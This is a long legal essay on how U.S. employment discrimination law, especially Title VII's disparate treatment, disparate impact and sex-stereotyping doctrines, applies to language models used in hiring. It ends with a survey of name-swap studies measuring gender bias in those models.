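Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, centre the current form of the argument on proxies. They write about race, using the example of a lender's model that has no information about race but learns that people who shop at certain stores or live in certain areas are more likely to default. Those facts predict default partly because of what they reveal about race. The model works as the lender intended, yet it produces racial disparities "traceable neither to discriminatory purpose nor to racial classification."

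They defend both halves of that claim. On the question of purpose, they argue that a test of intent becomes "unworkable, if not incoherent," because complex systems resist the kind of explanation that would let a court infer what a person intended. On classification, they rely on *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which a prosecutor had removed Spanish-speaking jurors because he doubted that they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Supreme Court treated this reason as race-neutral, although it might well exclude Latino jurors disproportionately. O'Connor added that a reason can correlate with race, however closely, without being "based on race." If that is true of a prosecutor who knew whom he was removing, it seems even more true of a model that has never received that information.

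*Hernandez* was a case about the Constitution, not Title VII, and it concerned race rather than sex. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race, so an address can reveal a lot about a person's race, but it reveals little about their sex because men and women mostly live at the same addresses. First names and pronouns, however, reveal sex more directly than anything in the lender's file reveals race, and an employer who leaves them in the data can't claim that the model had no information about sex. The proxy argument is therefore strongest for employers who have removed the obvious signals of sex.

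Bornstein's side can reply that an employer might use a proxy because of sex, which is plainly right when somebody chose the proxy for what it reveals. Kim recalls that Target once used shopping records to identify customers in early pregnancy and send them coupons for baby products. An employer with similar data could avoid hiring pregnant women without asking about pregnancy. This would be disparate treatment even if the data had no column for pregnancy.

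The reply is also strong when a feature matters only because it reveals sex. Suppose a model deducts points for a degree from a women's college. If the college's graduates do the job worse than other women, the deduction reflects something about the college. If they do it just as well, the degree shows only that the applicant is a woman, and the model is deducting points for that. An employer who learns this and keeps the deduction is hard to distinguish from one who deducts points because the applicant is a woman.

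An employer who never learns that its model deducts points for a college can still answer that nobody chose the college for any reason. The two sides are then back to their original disagreement about whether disparate treatment requires somebody to know. The government's complaint against Meta didn't settle that question, because it alleged that people at the company had known about the encoded information since 2018. A language model makes the plaintiff's task even harder, because it has no list of features where she could find the college and its deduction.

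### How a disparate impact claim runs

If disparate treatment is unavailable, a woman whom the model marked down has to sue over its results. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a written test for certain jobs. The Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless they relate to job performance. Congress wrote this rule into Title VII in 1991.

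Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply for a job, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 70 on a model's rating. Forty women and 120 men do. A woman who sues must first identify the particular practice she is challenging, here the model and its cutoff. If the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets her challenge the whole process as one practice, which helps when nobody can explain how the model works.

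She must then show that the practice caused a disparity. The model passed 10 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a group's selection rate as suspect, as a rule of thumb, if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is half the men's, which is below that threshold.

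The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, perhaps by showing that people who score above 70 do the work better. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a different practice would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm, according to a National Women's Law Center guide for workers (2026). She might, for example, produce a version of the model that predicts performance about as well and passes 17 percent of the women.

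A disparate impact plaintiff never has to show what anyone intended, or even that the model relied on a stereotype. The weak point in her case is the employer's defence that the model is "job related". Kim notes that the early cases concerned written tests built on psychological theories of ability, which an established profession knew how to check. Plaintiffs have won few cases outside that setting. A data-mining model has no theory behind it. If it uses a certain make of car to predict better job performance, an employer can call the car "job related" in the sense that it correlates with performance. But every such model consists of correlations, so if correlation is enough, any reasonably constructed model will pass.

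Kim nevertheless rejects Barocas and Selbst's conclusion that Title VII seems to permit these models. She would make the employer prove that a model is statistically valid and that its predictions are meaningful for the job. She relies on a part of the statute that forbids employers to "classify" applicants in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of sex. Lawyers usually treat those words as the textual basis for disparate impact. Kim points out that Congress put the impact test in a new subsection in 1991 and left the older words unchanged. She reads the older words as a direct ban on sorting people in ways that worsen inequality, whatever the employer intended.

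This reading is ingenious, and courts that accepted it would not have to decide whether a model can have a motive. But the Supreme Court eventually explained *Griggs* as an interpretation of the same words, so a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the words support both readings.

### Why software may suit the test

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, contrary to the pessimists, that disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against the people it was written to regulate. (This is Yunsieg Kim, a different law professor.)

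One reason is that an algorithm applies the same criteria with the same weights every time, while a manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on the time of day, the order in which she reads them or her mood. Language models add some randomness, so a résumé might score 71 on one run and 68 on the next. But the scores come from a fixed distribution, and their average over thousands of résumés is stable enough to test.

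A lawyer can also rerun an algorithm to show that one process produced all the results, which the women who sued Wal-Mart could not do with its managers. In May 2025, the court in *Mobley v. Workday* called Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy" when it gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. That ruling was procedural and did not find that the software discriminates. Rerunning also helps with the search for a less discriminatory alternative. A developer can remove a feature, retrain the model or substitute a simpler one, and then measure the difference, but nobody can redesign how a manager thinks.

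Kim and Eisler answer the complaint that nobody can see inside these systems by arguing that "human cognition is the original black box." A manager's decision mixes official criteria, office culture, bias and emotion, and no one can separate them afterwards. A model is a single process with inputs and outputs, and the plaintiff needs only those to show a disparity. They add that the opacity hurts the employer, who will struggle to prove that a model is necessary when its own engineers can't explain it.

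The argument about the plaintiff's part of the case is convincing, at least if the vendor has kept the version of the model that scored her. The argument about the employer's defence seems too optimistic. If a court accepts the reading of "job related" that Pauline Kim fears, the employer only has to show that high scorers do well at work, without explaining the model.

Kim and Eisler argue that the law suits software well, but plaintiffs have not won many cases under it. They blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened their application, or which program in a chain of several rejected them. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, often outside business hours and once in less than an hour. Someone with that experience can guess that software was involved, but to show a disparity he needs to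 know how other applicants fared, and he sees only his own rejections.

Kim and Eisler's remedies are meant to produce that information. Civil rights groups have long sent testers to apply for homes they don't want, and Kim and Eisler would similarly let testers send made-up applicants through hiring software and sue over what they find. They would also require employers who use algorithms to report the results by sex and race, much as many employers already report the make-up of their workforce. Regulators would have a right to see a system's aggregate results, though not its code. All of this would fit within existing rules about what counts as discrimination, but it would also need a government that wanted to find disparate impact.

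### What the federal government has given up

But in April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop using disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible," review pending cases that relied on it, and explore whether federal law could override the states' versions. The EEOC had already taken down its 2023 guidance on how employers should check hiring software for disparate impact that January. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the agency has also stopped investigating disparate impact.

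In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact provisions of its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. Title VI does not forbid sex discrimination, so the change matters here mainly as a comparison. The Supreme Court had ended private disparate impact suits under Title VI in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to agencies. When the department rescinded its provisions, no one else could enforce them.

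On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact liability properly covers "only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination." Three days later, the Office concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by sex and other traits, creates no disparate impact liability at all.

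The Title VII opinion also changes the steps of a claim in the employer's favour. The employer would have to show only that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose," a standard almost any language model could meet if it ranks applicants better than chance. The Justice Department adds in its summary that the plaintiff's alternative must be equally effective.

The Office's version of business necessity also looks a lot like the one in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). There the Supreme Court let employers defend a practice that served their legitimate goals "in a significant way," and suggested that alternatives must be equally effective. Congress passed the 1991 Act partly to undo that decision. The Act put the burden of proving business necessity back on the employer and restored the earlier law on alternatives, although that law was unclear about how good an alternative had to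 be. A court that takes this history seriously should find the Office's version hard to accept.

Other agencies have followed the opinion. In July OPM, the federal personnel agency, removed references to the *Uniform Guidelines* from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective in January. Employers would then lose the federal government's standard instructions for showing that a selection test with unequal results is job-related.

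### What private plaintiffs and the states can still do

None of this repeals the statute. Banks and colleagues point out that the Office's opinion does not bind courts and cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 Act. A worker has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but she can sue even if the agency does not act on it. The judge in *Mobley* dismissed the plaintiffs' intentional discrimination claims early on, but they have pursued their disparate impact claims throughout the federal retreat.

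Private plaintiffs lose the help of the EEOC, which could demand documents before anyone filed a lawsuit. In 2023 the agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected applicants because of their age. If Kim and Eisler are right that lack of information is the main obstacle, losing the agency's investigators hurts plaintiffs more than losing its opinion of the law.

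Employers can also make the Office's arguments in court, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Those arguments have some support on the Supreme Court. Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that disparate impact rules put a "racial thumb on the scales" and predicted that they would conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court narrowed a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results, and told courts to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that *Callais* does not change Title VII, but they see no obvious reason why its logic would apply only to voting.

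Disparate impact law may be slightly easier to defend for sex than for race. The law blog Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Office's opinion concentrates on race. The Constitution makes it harder for a government to justify classifying people by race than by sex, so the constitutional objection is weaker when a rule makes employers consider differences between men and women. But Title VII uses the same impact test for both, and a ruling that narrowed it for one would probably narrow it for the other.

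Some states have moved in the other direction. Illinois makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination," a phrase that doesn't mention intent. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law, including its disparate impact rules, to hiring software. They also treat whether an employer tested for bias as relevant evidence. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted general disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools.

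The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The manager who never suspected her model of discriminating would be liable in Illinois if its results were bad enough, but not under the Texas act.

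When Barocas and Selbst wrote, a plaintiff who failed to prove disparate treatment could still claim disparate impact and might get federal help. The Office of Legal Counsel would now limit disparate impact to practices that probably conceal an intent to discriminate. If the Office is right, and if nobody intends the stereotypes in a language model, then Title VII does not reach the unsuspecting manager's model. A woman the model marked down for sounding pushy would have no claim under either theory unless she could show that somebody knew about the stereotypes.

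Banks and colleagues would prevent this by defending disparate impact and adapting it to AI. Bornstein would instead persuade courts that a decision based on a stereotype is disparate treatment even when nobody meant to stereotype. The federal measures of 2025 and 2026 do not block this argument, because they target liability for effects, not for treating someone worse because of sex. But the argument works only if *Price Waterhouse* made acting on a stereotype unlawful in itself, rather than merely allowing stereotyped remarks as evidence that a person had the motive the law still requires.

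## Whether stereotyping is itself unlawful or only evidence

Both sides rely on Brennan's opinion in *Price Waterhouse*, citing passages only a paragraph apart. Bornstein's side cites his statement that an employer who acts on a belief about what women cannot or must not be has acted on the basis of gender. They read it to mean that acting on a stereotype is sex discrimination, and that the plaintiff need not prove any further motive. Her opponents cite his warning that stereotyped remarks are not enough unless the plaintiff shows that the employer relied on her sex. They conclude that a stereotype is only evidence of the motive the law forbids.

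The passages are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because one is about decisions and the other is about remarks. An employer discriminates if he turns a woman down because he thinks women are soft, but not necessarily if his staff say such things over lunch. Price Waterhouse complained that Hopkins had proved only "discrimination in the air." Brennan quoted her lawyers' reply that this was discrimination "brought to ground and visited upon" an employee.

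Kennedy put the evidence view most bluntly, writing in his dissent that "Title VII creates no independent cause of action for sex stereotyping." He objected to Judge Gesell's ruling, which had partly blamed the firm for failing to alert its partners to the dangers of stereotyping. Kennedy found no "duty to sensitize" in the statute, and he quoted a judge in the court below who feared that such theories would make Title VII "an engine for rooting out sexist thoughts." Brennan did not defend a duty to sensitize either. He replied in a footnote that Gesell had mentioned the firm's inaction only to show that it had never disowned the comments. A duty to test a language model for stereotypes before using it would be the modern equivalent, and none of the 1989 opinions creates one.

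O'Connor relied on the history of the statute, which critics in 1964 had called a "thought control bill." Senator Case had answered that to violate it, an employer would have to commit "some specific external act, more than a mental act." She therefore refused to let stray remarks shift the burden of proof to the employer, although she allowed that they might help to prove sexual harassment. For example, a partner's reference to "a lady candidate" would show that he noticed Hopkins's sex, but not that he held it against her.

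Brennan's broad passage may also not bind later courts. Bernstein, in *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2013), tentatively classes it as dicta, meaning remarks that were not necessary to the result. The formal holding was about the burden of proof, and no federal statute forbids stereotyping by name. But lower courts have relied on the passage for decades, so an employer would be unwise to count on the argument that it is dicta.

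### A stereotyped profile and a separate decision

Suppose a company has a language model write a profile of every applicant, and a manager then hires whoever does best on a timed coding test. In the profile of one applicant, Maria, the model writes that she is nurturing and might not enjoy a competitive team. She does badly on the test and does not get the job.

If the manager never opened the profile, Maria loses on either reading. Even Brennan's broad passage is about an employer who "acts," and nobody acted on the profile. If the manager used the profiles to decide who could take the test and left Maria out, her case is much like Hopkins's. The company asked for the profiles, hers contained a stereotype, the manager relied on it, and nobody disowned it.

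The harder case is a manager who read the profile and the test result together and does not know how much the profile affected the decision. If using a stereotyped evaluation is itself unlawful, Maria only has to show that it was part of the process. If the stereotype is only evidence, she has to persuade a judge or jury that her sex was one of the reasons for the decision. That may not be very hard. Brennan thought it plausible, and perhaps "inevitable", to conclude that the Policy Board had considered all the comments it collected, including the stereotyped ones. But the Board routinely relied heavily on comments. Maria would have much less evidence against a manager who skimmed the profile and then hired by test score.

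Hopkins tried to avoid this problem in the Supreme Court. She argued that the firm had broken a different part of Title VII by subjecting her to a biased process that "tended to deprive" a woman of partnership, whatever its effect on the result. Pauline Kim relies on the same statutory language in her argument about hiring algorithms. Brennan declined to consider the point because Hopkins had not raised it in the lower courts. If a court accepted her argument now, Maria could challenge the use of the profiles without showing how they affected her own rejection, though she would still have to show that they tended to deprive women of jobs.

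### Compared with whom?

The two readings differ more sharply over whom the plaintiff must compare herself with. Estlund's narrow reading confines the ruling to the double bind. Herz's narrow reading is slightly different, and treats a stereotype as unlawful only if it puts one sex at a disadvantage to the other. His broad reading prohibits judging employees by criteria that reflect biased thinking about sex, and a woman can make her case by pointing to another woman who fits the stereotype better.

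On Herz's broad reading, the secretary in *Galdieri-Ambrosini v. National Realty* (1998) should have won her case, but she lost. She complained that her employer gave lighter work and more lenient treatment to a more conventionally feminine colleague, who brought the boss coffee unasked and cleared away his cup. A jury found for her, but the trial judge overrode the verdict. The federal appeals court in New York sided with the judge because the better-treated employees were also women and nothing showed that the secretary's sex had made a difference.

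Herz finds support for that reading in the 1991 amendment, under which an employer can be liable even if sex made no difference to the outcome. He infers that the wrong lies in the stereotype rather than in any difference between how men and women fare. That inference seems too quick, because the amendment sets out what happens once sex has been shown to be a factor, and the secretary's difficulty was showing that it was a factor at all.

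Herz's argument also poses a problem for anyone suing over a model. An earlier draft of the bill said "contributing" factor, and Congress changed the word to "motivating." Herz reads the change as a sign that Congress cared about the employer's reasoning and not just the causes of the decision. A stereotype inside a model is plainly one of those causes, but it is much less clearly part of the reasoning of a manager who saw only a score. Under the broad reading, the plaintiff would not need to find a better-treated man, but on Herz's account of the amendment, she might still need to find a person with a motive.

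### Isabell Slack and Ann Hopkins

Herz's main contribution is to separate two kinds of stereotype that Brennan had put in one sentence. He pairs Hopkins with Isabell Slack, a Black industrial worker at Havens International. In 1968, Slack's supervisor told her to clean the department and excused a white coworker. When Slack asked why, he said that Black people were hired to clean "because they clean better." A federal appeals court found race discrimination in *Slack v. Havens* (1975), and the finding needed little explanation.

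The supervisor ignored how well Slack herself cleaned. He assumed she had a trait because of her race, which is a descriptive stereotype (Herz calls it ascriptive). Price Waterhouse assessed Hopkins as an individual, and she did not seriously dispute its account of her behaviour. Some partners held that behaviour against her because they thought it did not suit a woman, which is a prescriptive stereotype. As Herz points out, a prescription cannot be factually wrong, so evidence that the woman does not fit the stereotype cannot refute an employer who already knows this and objects to it.

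The two kinds of stereotype also need different proof. Slack could point to the white coworker. A prescriptive stereotype hurts only the people who break the norm, so an employer may treat most women well and still punish one like Hopkins. A plaintiff then has to show that the norm is about sex. In the cases Herz describes, plaintiffs have done so by citing their harassers' insults, calling expert witnesses, or asking the judge to recognize a familiar stereotype.

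The difference might appear in a model's scores. In a hypothetical example, two models each rate the same application under a man's name and a woman's, once with a cover letter that reveals nothing about temperament and once with one that is plainly forceful.

| Cover letter | Model A, Andrew | Model A, Anna | Model B, Andrew | Model B, Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing about temperament | 74 | 68 | 72 | 72 |
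| Plainly forceful | 78 | 78 | 78 | 66 |

Model A behaves like Slack's supervisor. It fills a gap in Anna's file with an assumption about women, then drops the assumption once the letter describes her. Model B behaves like Hopkins's partners. It rates Anna and Andrew equally until the letter describes them as forceful, then lowers her rating and raises his. An investigator who tested only the bland letter would see equal ratings from Model B and clear it.

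A model's scoring is probably more likely to resemble Model A. A model that scores applicants estimates something unobserved, such as future performance, from a short file, and it fills gaps in the file with patterns from its training text. Descriptive stereotypes work the same way. But the training text also records how people have judged forceful women, and a model that has learned to predict those judgments can reproduce the penalty, as in Bornstein's example of the biased supervisors. Experiments are needed to determine how often either pattern occurs.

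The law on prescriptive stereotypes fits such a model awkwardly even when the pattern is there. Brennan wrote of an employer "insisting" that women match a stereotype, and Thomas Beyer told Hopkins exactly what to change. Nobody has told Anna of any such demand, so she can't comply with it or defy it. The employer may have no view about how women should write cover letters, and the model has only predicted that other people would have disapproved.

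Her position is otherwise the same as Hopkins's, since she loses points for being forceful that a man would not lose. She might therefore do better to rely on the change-one-thing test from *Bostock* than on Brennan's language about insisting. Under that test, she has to show that the twelve points depended on her sex and that she lost the job because of them. She would still face the argument that disparate treatment requires intent, but she would not also have to explain how software can insist on something.

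### Waiters, printers and bartenders

The courts that extended the doctrine furthest were dealing with people who plainly did insist that an employee match a stereotype. Antonio Sanchez was a host and then a waiter at a restaurant chain in Washington State. His coworkers and a supervisor called him "she" and "her," and coworkers mocked him for carrying his tray like a woman. In *Nichols v. Azteca Restaurant Enterprises* (2001), the federal appeals court for the western states held that this was sex discrimination, because the abuse reflected a belief that Sanchez "did not act as a man should act." He was not in a double bind, since carrying his tray in a more masculine way would not have made him a worse waiter. The court must therefore have been applying a broader rule than the one against double binds.

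*Prowel v. Wise Business Forms* (2009) involved a gay man at a printing company whose coworkers used antigay slurs, accused him of having AIDS and left lubricating jelly in his workspace. At the time, courts held that Title VII did not cover sexual orientation, and many judges suspected gay plaintiffs of using *Price Waterhouse* to get around that. The appeals court in Philadelphia nevertheless let Prowel pursue a claim that his coworkers had harassed him for being effeminate. (Since *Bostock*, a gay employee no longer has to separate the two.)

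These rulings establish that men can bring such claims, so a model that marks down a male nursery teacher for seeming too gentle raises the same issue as one that marks down Anna.

The appeals court that had protected Sanchez did not extend that protection to dress codes. In *Jespersen v. Harrah's Operating Co.* (2006), it ruled against Darlene Jespersen, a bartender at a Harrah's casino who lost her job after she refused to follow a new rule requiring female bartenders to wear makeup and forbidding men to wear it. The court held that an employer may set different grooming rules for men and women if the rules do not burden one sex more than the other, and Jespersen had offered no evidence of how much time or money the makeup required. The judges also rejected her stereotyping claim because they feared that accepting it would come "perilously close" to letting employees sue over any appearance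 rule that conflicted with their self-image.

*Enforcing Femininity*, a law review critique, argues that the *Jespersen* court was wrong to find no sex stereotyping in the makeup rule. The criticism is persuasive because Beyer's advice to Hopkins included wearing makeup, and the Supreme Court treated that advice as the clearest evidence in the case. The idea that a rule is lawful if it burdens both sexes equally also looks weaker since *Bostock*, where the Court refused to excuse an employer on the ground that it was equally strict with both sexes. But *Bostock* left dress codes undecided, so an employer could still cite *Jespersen* if its interview-coaching software told women to wear makeup and men to cut their hair.

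Yuracko's *Soul of a Woman* (2013) offers an explanation for why Sanchez won and Jespersen lost. Courts say they forbid sex stereotyping, but Yuracko thinks their decisions follow a rule they have never stated. In her view, courts first ask how hard it would be for the worker to conform. If it would be easy, the claim fails. If it would be painful or nearly impossible, they presume the demand is unlawful, and the employer has to give a business reason for it.

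Sanchez could hardly have changed the way he walked, and the restaurant had no business reason for wanting him to. Jespersen could have put on makeup, so the judges treated her refusal as a matter of taste. Other courts reasoned the same way about a male grocery worker's ear stud and Wal-Mart's rule against long hair for men. Yuracko also explains the success of several transgender plaintiffs, who used medical evidence to show how much conforming would hurt them.

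Yuracko criticizes this rule because it rewards plaintiffs who can show that their nonconformity is deep-seated, and the easiest way to show that is to fit the other sex's stereotype as fully as possible. A woman who objects only to makeup looks fussy and less sincere than one who rejects everything feminine. The courts then protect a few individuals while reinforcing the sex categories that led to the discrimination.

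### A father asks for leave

The scholars' accounts lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a firm uses a language model to rate each employee's commitment from the personnel file, and promotes anyone who scores at least 7 out of 10. Daniel's file contains a request for three months of parental leave. The model's output gives him a 5, with the explanation that the request suggests his priorities lie outside work. Without the request, he would have scored 8.

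Whether this has anything to do with sex depends on how the model scores a mother. Suppose it gives a woman with the same file an 8. It has treated her leave as ordinary and his as a warning, and he has lost a promotion she would have won. Herz's distinction helps describe the problem, though this example does not fit neatly on one side. The man's score may reflect an assumption that a man who asks for leave must be unusually uninterested in his job, or it may reproduce the disapproval such men have met with. Herz himself has trouble keeping the categories apart. In his footnotes on *Back v. Hastings* (2004), a case about an employer's doubts that a mother could be devoted to her work, he calls the stereotype ascriptive in one place and prescriptive in another.

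Daniel has a good claim on either description. In *Nevada v. Hibbs* (2003), a case a man brought over family leave, Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion for the Supreme Court recognized the "pervasive sex-role stereotype that caring for family members is women's work." If the firm argued that asking for leave really is a stronger sign of low commitment in men, because fewer men ask for it, it would be relying on a true average, which is not a defense under *Manhart*.

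Now suppose that the mother gets a 5 as well. On the narrow reading Daniel has no claim of disparate treatment, since the model would have treated him no better as a woman. On Herz's broad reading he could compare himself with men who took no leave, and argue that the firm's idea of commitment assumes a worker with somebody else at home. The argument has something to it, but the comparison proves very little. It would come out the same way if the firm simply preferred people who were at their desks. A woman with the same score could more easily argue disparate impact, if more women than men take leave. (Whatever Title VII provides, the Family and Medical Leave Act may separately protect them both from being penalized for taking leave.)

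Yuracko's account turns on how much Daniel would have to give up to behave as the model expects a man to. He would lose three months with a new baby, a much heavier burden than removing an ear stud. Even the court that upheld Wal-Mart's rule on hair distinguished it from rules that burden marriage or child rearing. So the presumption would probably arise, and the firm would have to justify the rating. But the account would also push Daniel to present himself as a devoted full-time carer, because that would be more convincing than saying he wanted some time at home, although the stereotype hurts both kinds of men. A court might also wonder how to measure the burden of obeying a norm that Daniel never heard about until the promotion list came out.

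Bernstein argues that stereotyping is wrong when it takes away people's freedom without good cause, and that the law should judge the harm from the standpoint of a reasonable member of the stereotyped group. A reasonable father would see that the rating makes him choose between leave and promotion. That harm could be justified only if the generalization were reliable enough. Bernstein would condemn a generalization that people in power impose without properly considering whether it is true, or without weighing its truth against the harm it does. The firm in the example accepted what the model wrote without checking whether employees who take leave are less committed.

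This account fits software better than the others because it depends on what the firm failed to check, not on whether anyone held the belief. Bernstein describes stereotyping as a technology. The word "stereotype" comes from printing, where a solid plate reproduced the same text repeatedly without a scribe. She argues that stereotypes spread prejudice in much the same way, with the people who pass them on hardly noticing. She was writing about people, but this is also a fair description of a language model.

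But her account has two legal gaps. She acknowledges that she does not propose a rule Daniel could use in court. Her test would also excuse a harmful generalization if it were accurate enough and the employer had thought about it properly. Under *Manhart*, an employer that sorts people by sex cannot use that excuse. Bernstein explains well why the rating is unfair to Daniel, but Daniel would still have to prove that he received it because of his sex.

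### What *Skrmetti* adds

The Supreme Court returned to stereotypes in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), a constitutional case rather than a Title VII case. Tennessee had barred doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria. The challengers argued, among other things, that the law enforced sex stereotypes, since one of its stated aims was to encourage minors to appreciate their sex. The Court upheld the law 6–3.

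Chief Justice Roberts accepted that stereotypes can invalidate a law that classifies people by sex, but he held that this law classified by age and medical use. Its aims did not call for closer scrutiny unless the state had acted with an invidious purpose, which the challengers had not argued. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the law plainly classified by sex.

Under the majority's approach, a court looks for a sex classification or a bad purpose before it considers stereotypes, which is close to saying that a stereotype is not a wrong in itself. An employer whose instructions to its model never mention sex could argue that it neither classified by sex nor had a bad purpose. That argument is weaker under Title VII, where the question is whether an employer treated an individual worse because of sex, since an employer can do so when applying a neutrally worded rule. The Court also declined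 to decide whether *Bostock*'s reasoning applies outside Title VII, and it did not change how that reasoning works within it.

In its next term the Court took up state laws that keep transgender girls and women off female sports teams. *Little v. Hecox* arose under the Constitution, and *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* under both the Constitution and Title IX, which forbids sex discrimination in education. Neither was an employment case. Under Title VII, a plaintiff like Anna or Daniel still has to connect the stereotype to a decision and the decision to sex. With a language model, that depends first on whether the scores change when the applicant's sex does.

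## What tests of language models have found

Most of the evidence comes from name-swap tests, which give a model the same file under a woman's name and a man's name and compare the results. Economists first used the method on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Software is easier to test because a researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times.

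Some early tests of language models found a preference for men, but most later ones found a small preference for women. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the job.

### The early tests

In *What's in a Name?* (2025, first released in 2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and several other models for advice about a named person. Some of the prompts asked what starting salary to offer a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. Others asked about things unrelated to work, such as how much to pay someone for a used bicycle. With 42 prompts, 40 names and 100 repetitions of each combination, they collected 168,000 responses. Names associated with white men generally got the best results and names associated with Black women the worst.

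Giving the model a relevant number, such as the candidate's previous salary, removed the gap in most scenarios. Describing the person without giving a number had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gap. The first finding would be expected if the models were using descriptive stereotypes to supply information missing from the file.

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues had five models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompts didn't specify the outcome, so the model had to choose one. The researchers varied the applicant's first name (from a set of 300), the job, the stated level of qualification and the phrasing of the prompt, and collected more than 2 million emails from GPT-3.5, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2. The acceptance rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 1.60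 to 3.78 percentage points, depending on the model. Applicants with Hispanic men's names had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models.

The effect of sex was inconsistent. When the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified," Mistral accepted 52.8 percent of white men and 42.9 percent of white women. When the prompt said nothing about qualifications, white women did slightly better than white men. For the job of secretary, GPT-3.5 accepted 21.5 percent of white men and 25.75 percent of white women, which looks like the stereotype that secretaries should be women. An and colleagues hoped that no employer would use a model in exactly this way, and offered their results as an early warning.

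Researchers at the University of Washington reported a much more lopsided result in 2024. They tested three models that rank résumés by how closely each matches a job description, and found that the models favoured names associated with women only 11 percent of the time.

### Later models mostly favour women

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarizes an experiment that Jiafu An, Danfang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai published in *PNAS Nexus*. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned education, experience and skills. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B scored the résumés out of 100. All five models gave women higher scores than men.

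GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points higher than men on average, but the gap varied by race. White women scored 0.22 points above white men, while Black women scored 0.68 points above Black men, who had the lowest scores of the four groups. These small differences matter to candidates near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would pass. A white woman's chance of passing would be 1.4 percentage points higher than a white man's, a Black woman's 1.7 points higher and a Black man's 1.4 points lower.

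*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) made a larger comparison, covering thirteen models. The researchers took 6,007 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, built pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each model assessed 48,048 pairs of men and women. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered "yes" for men 1.92 percentage points more often than for women. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, with the largest gap in Claude 3 Haiku. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no measurable gap.

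These averages offset rejected men against rejected women, which an employer could not do under *Bostock*. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Some of these results may reflect the particular name rather than the sex it signals, since names also suggest age and class.

Whether GPT-3.5 favours men or women also depends on the task. It favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and women when Jiafu An's group asked for a score. In the experiment with the emails, it accepted women about 2 percentage points more often than men. The researchers may also have used different versions of the model.

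The preference for women also appears outside American job applications. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting, using 2,976 pairs of scores. Women scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average, and they also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. GPT-4o had the strongest preference, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap for Llama 3.3 70B was small enough to be due to chance.

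### Adding a real company to the prompt

Most of these prompts were much simpler than anything an employer would write. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether that affected the results. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names and pronouns, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet (made by Anthropic, where Marks works) and several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

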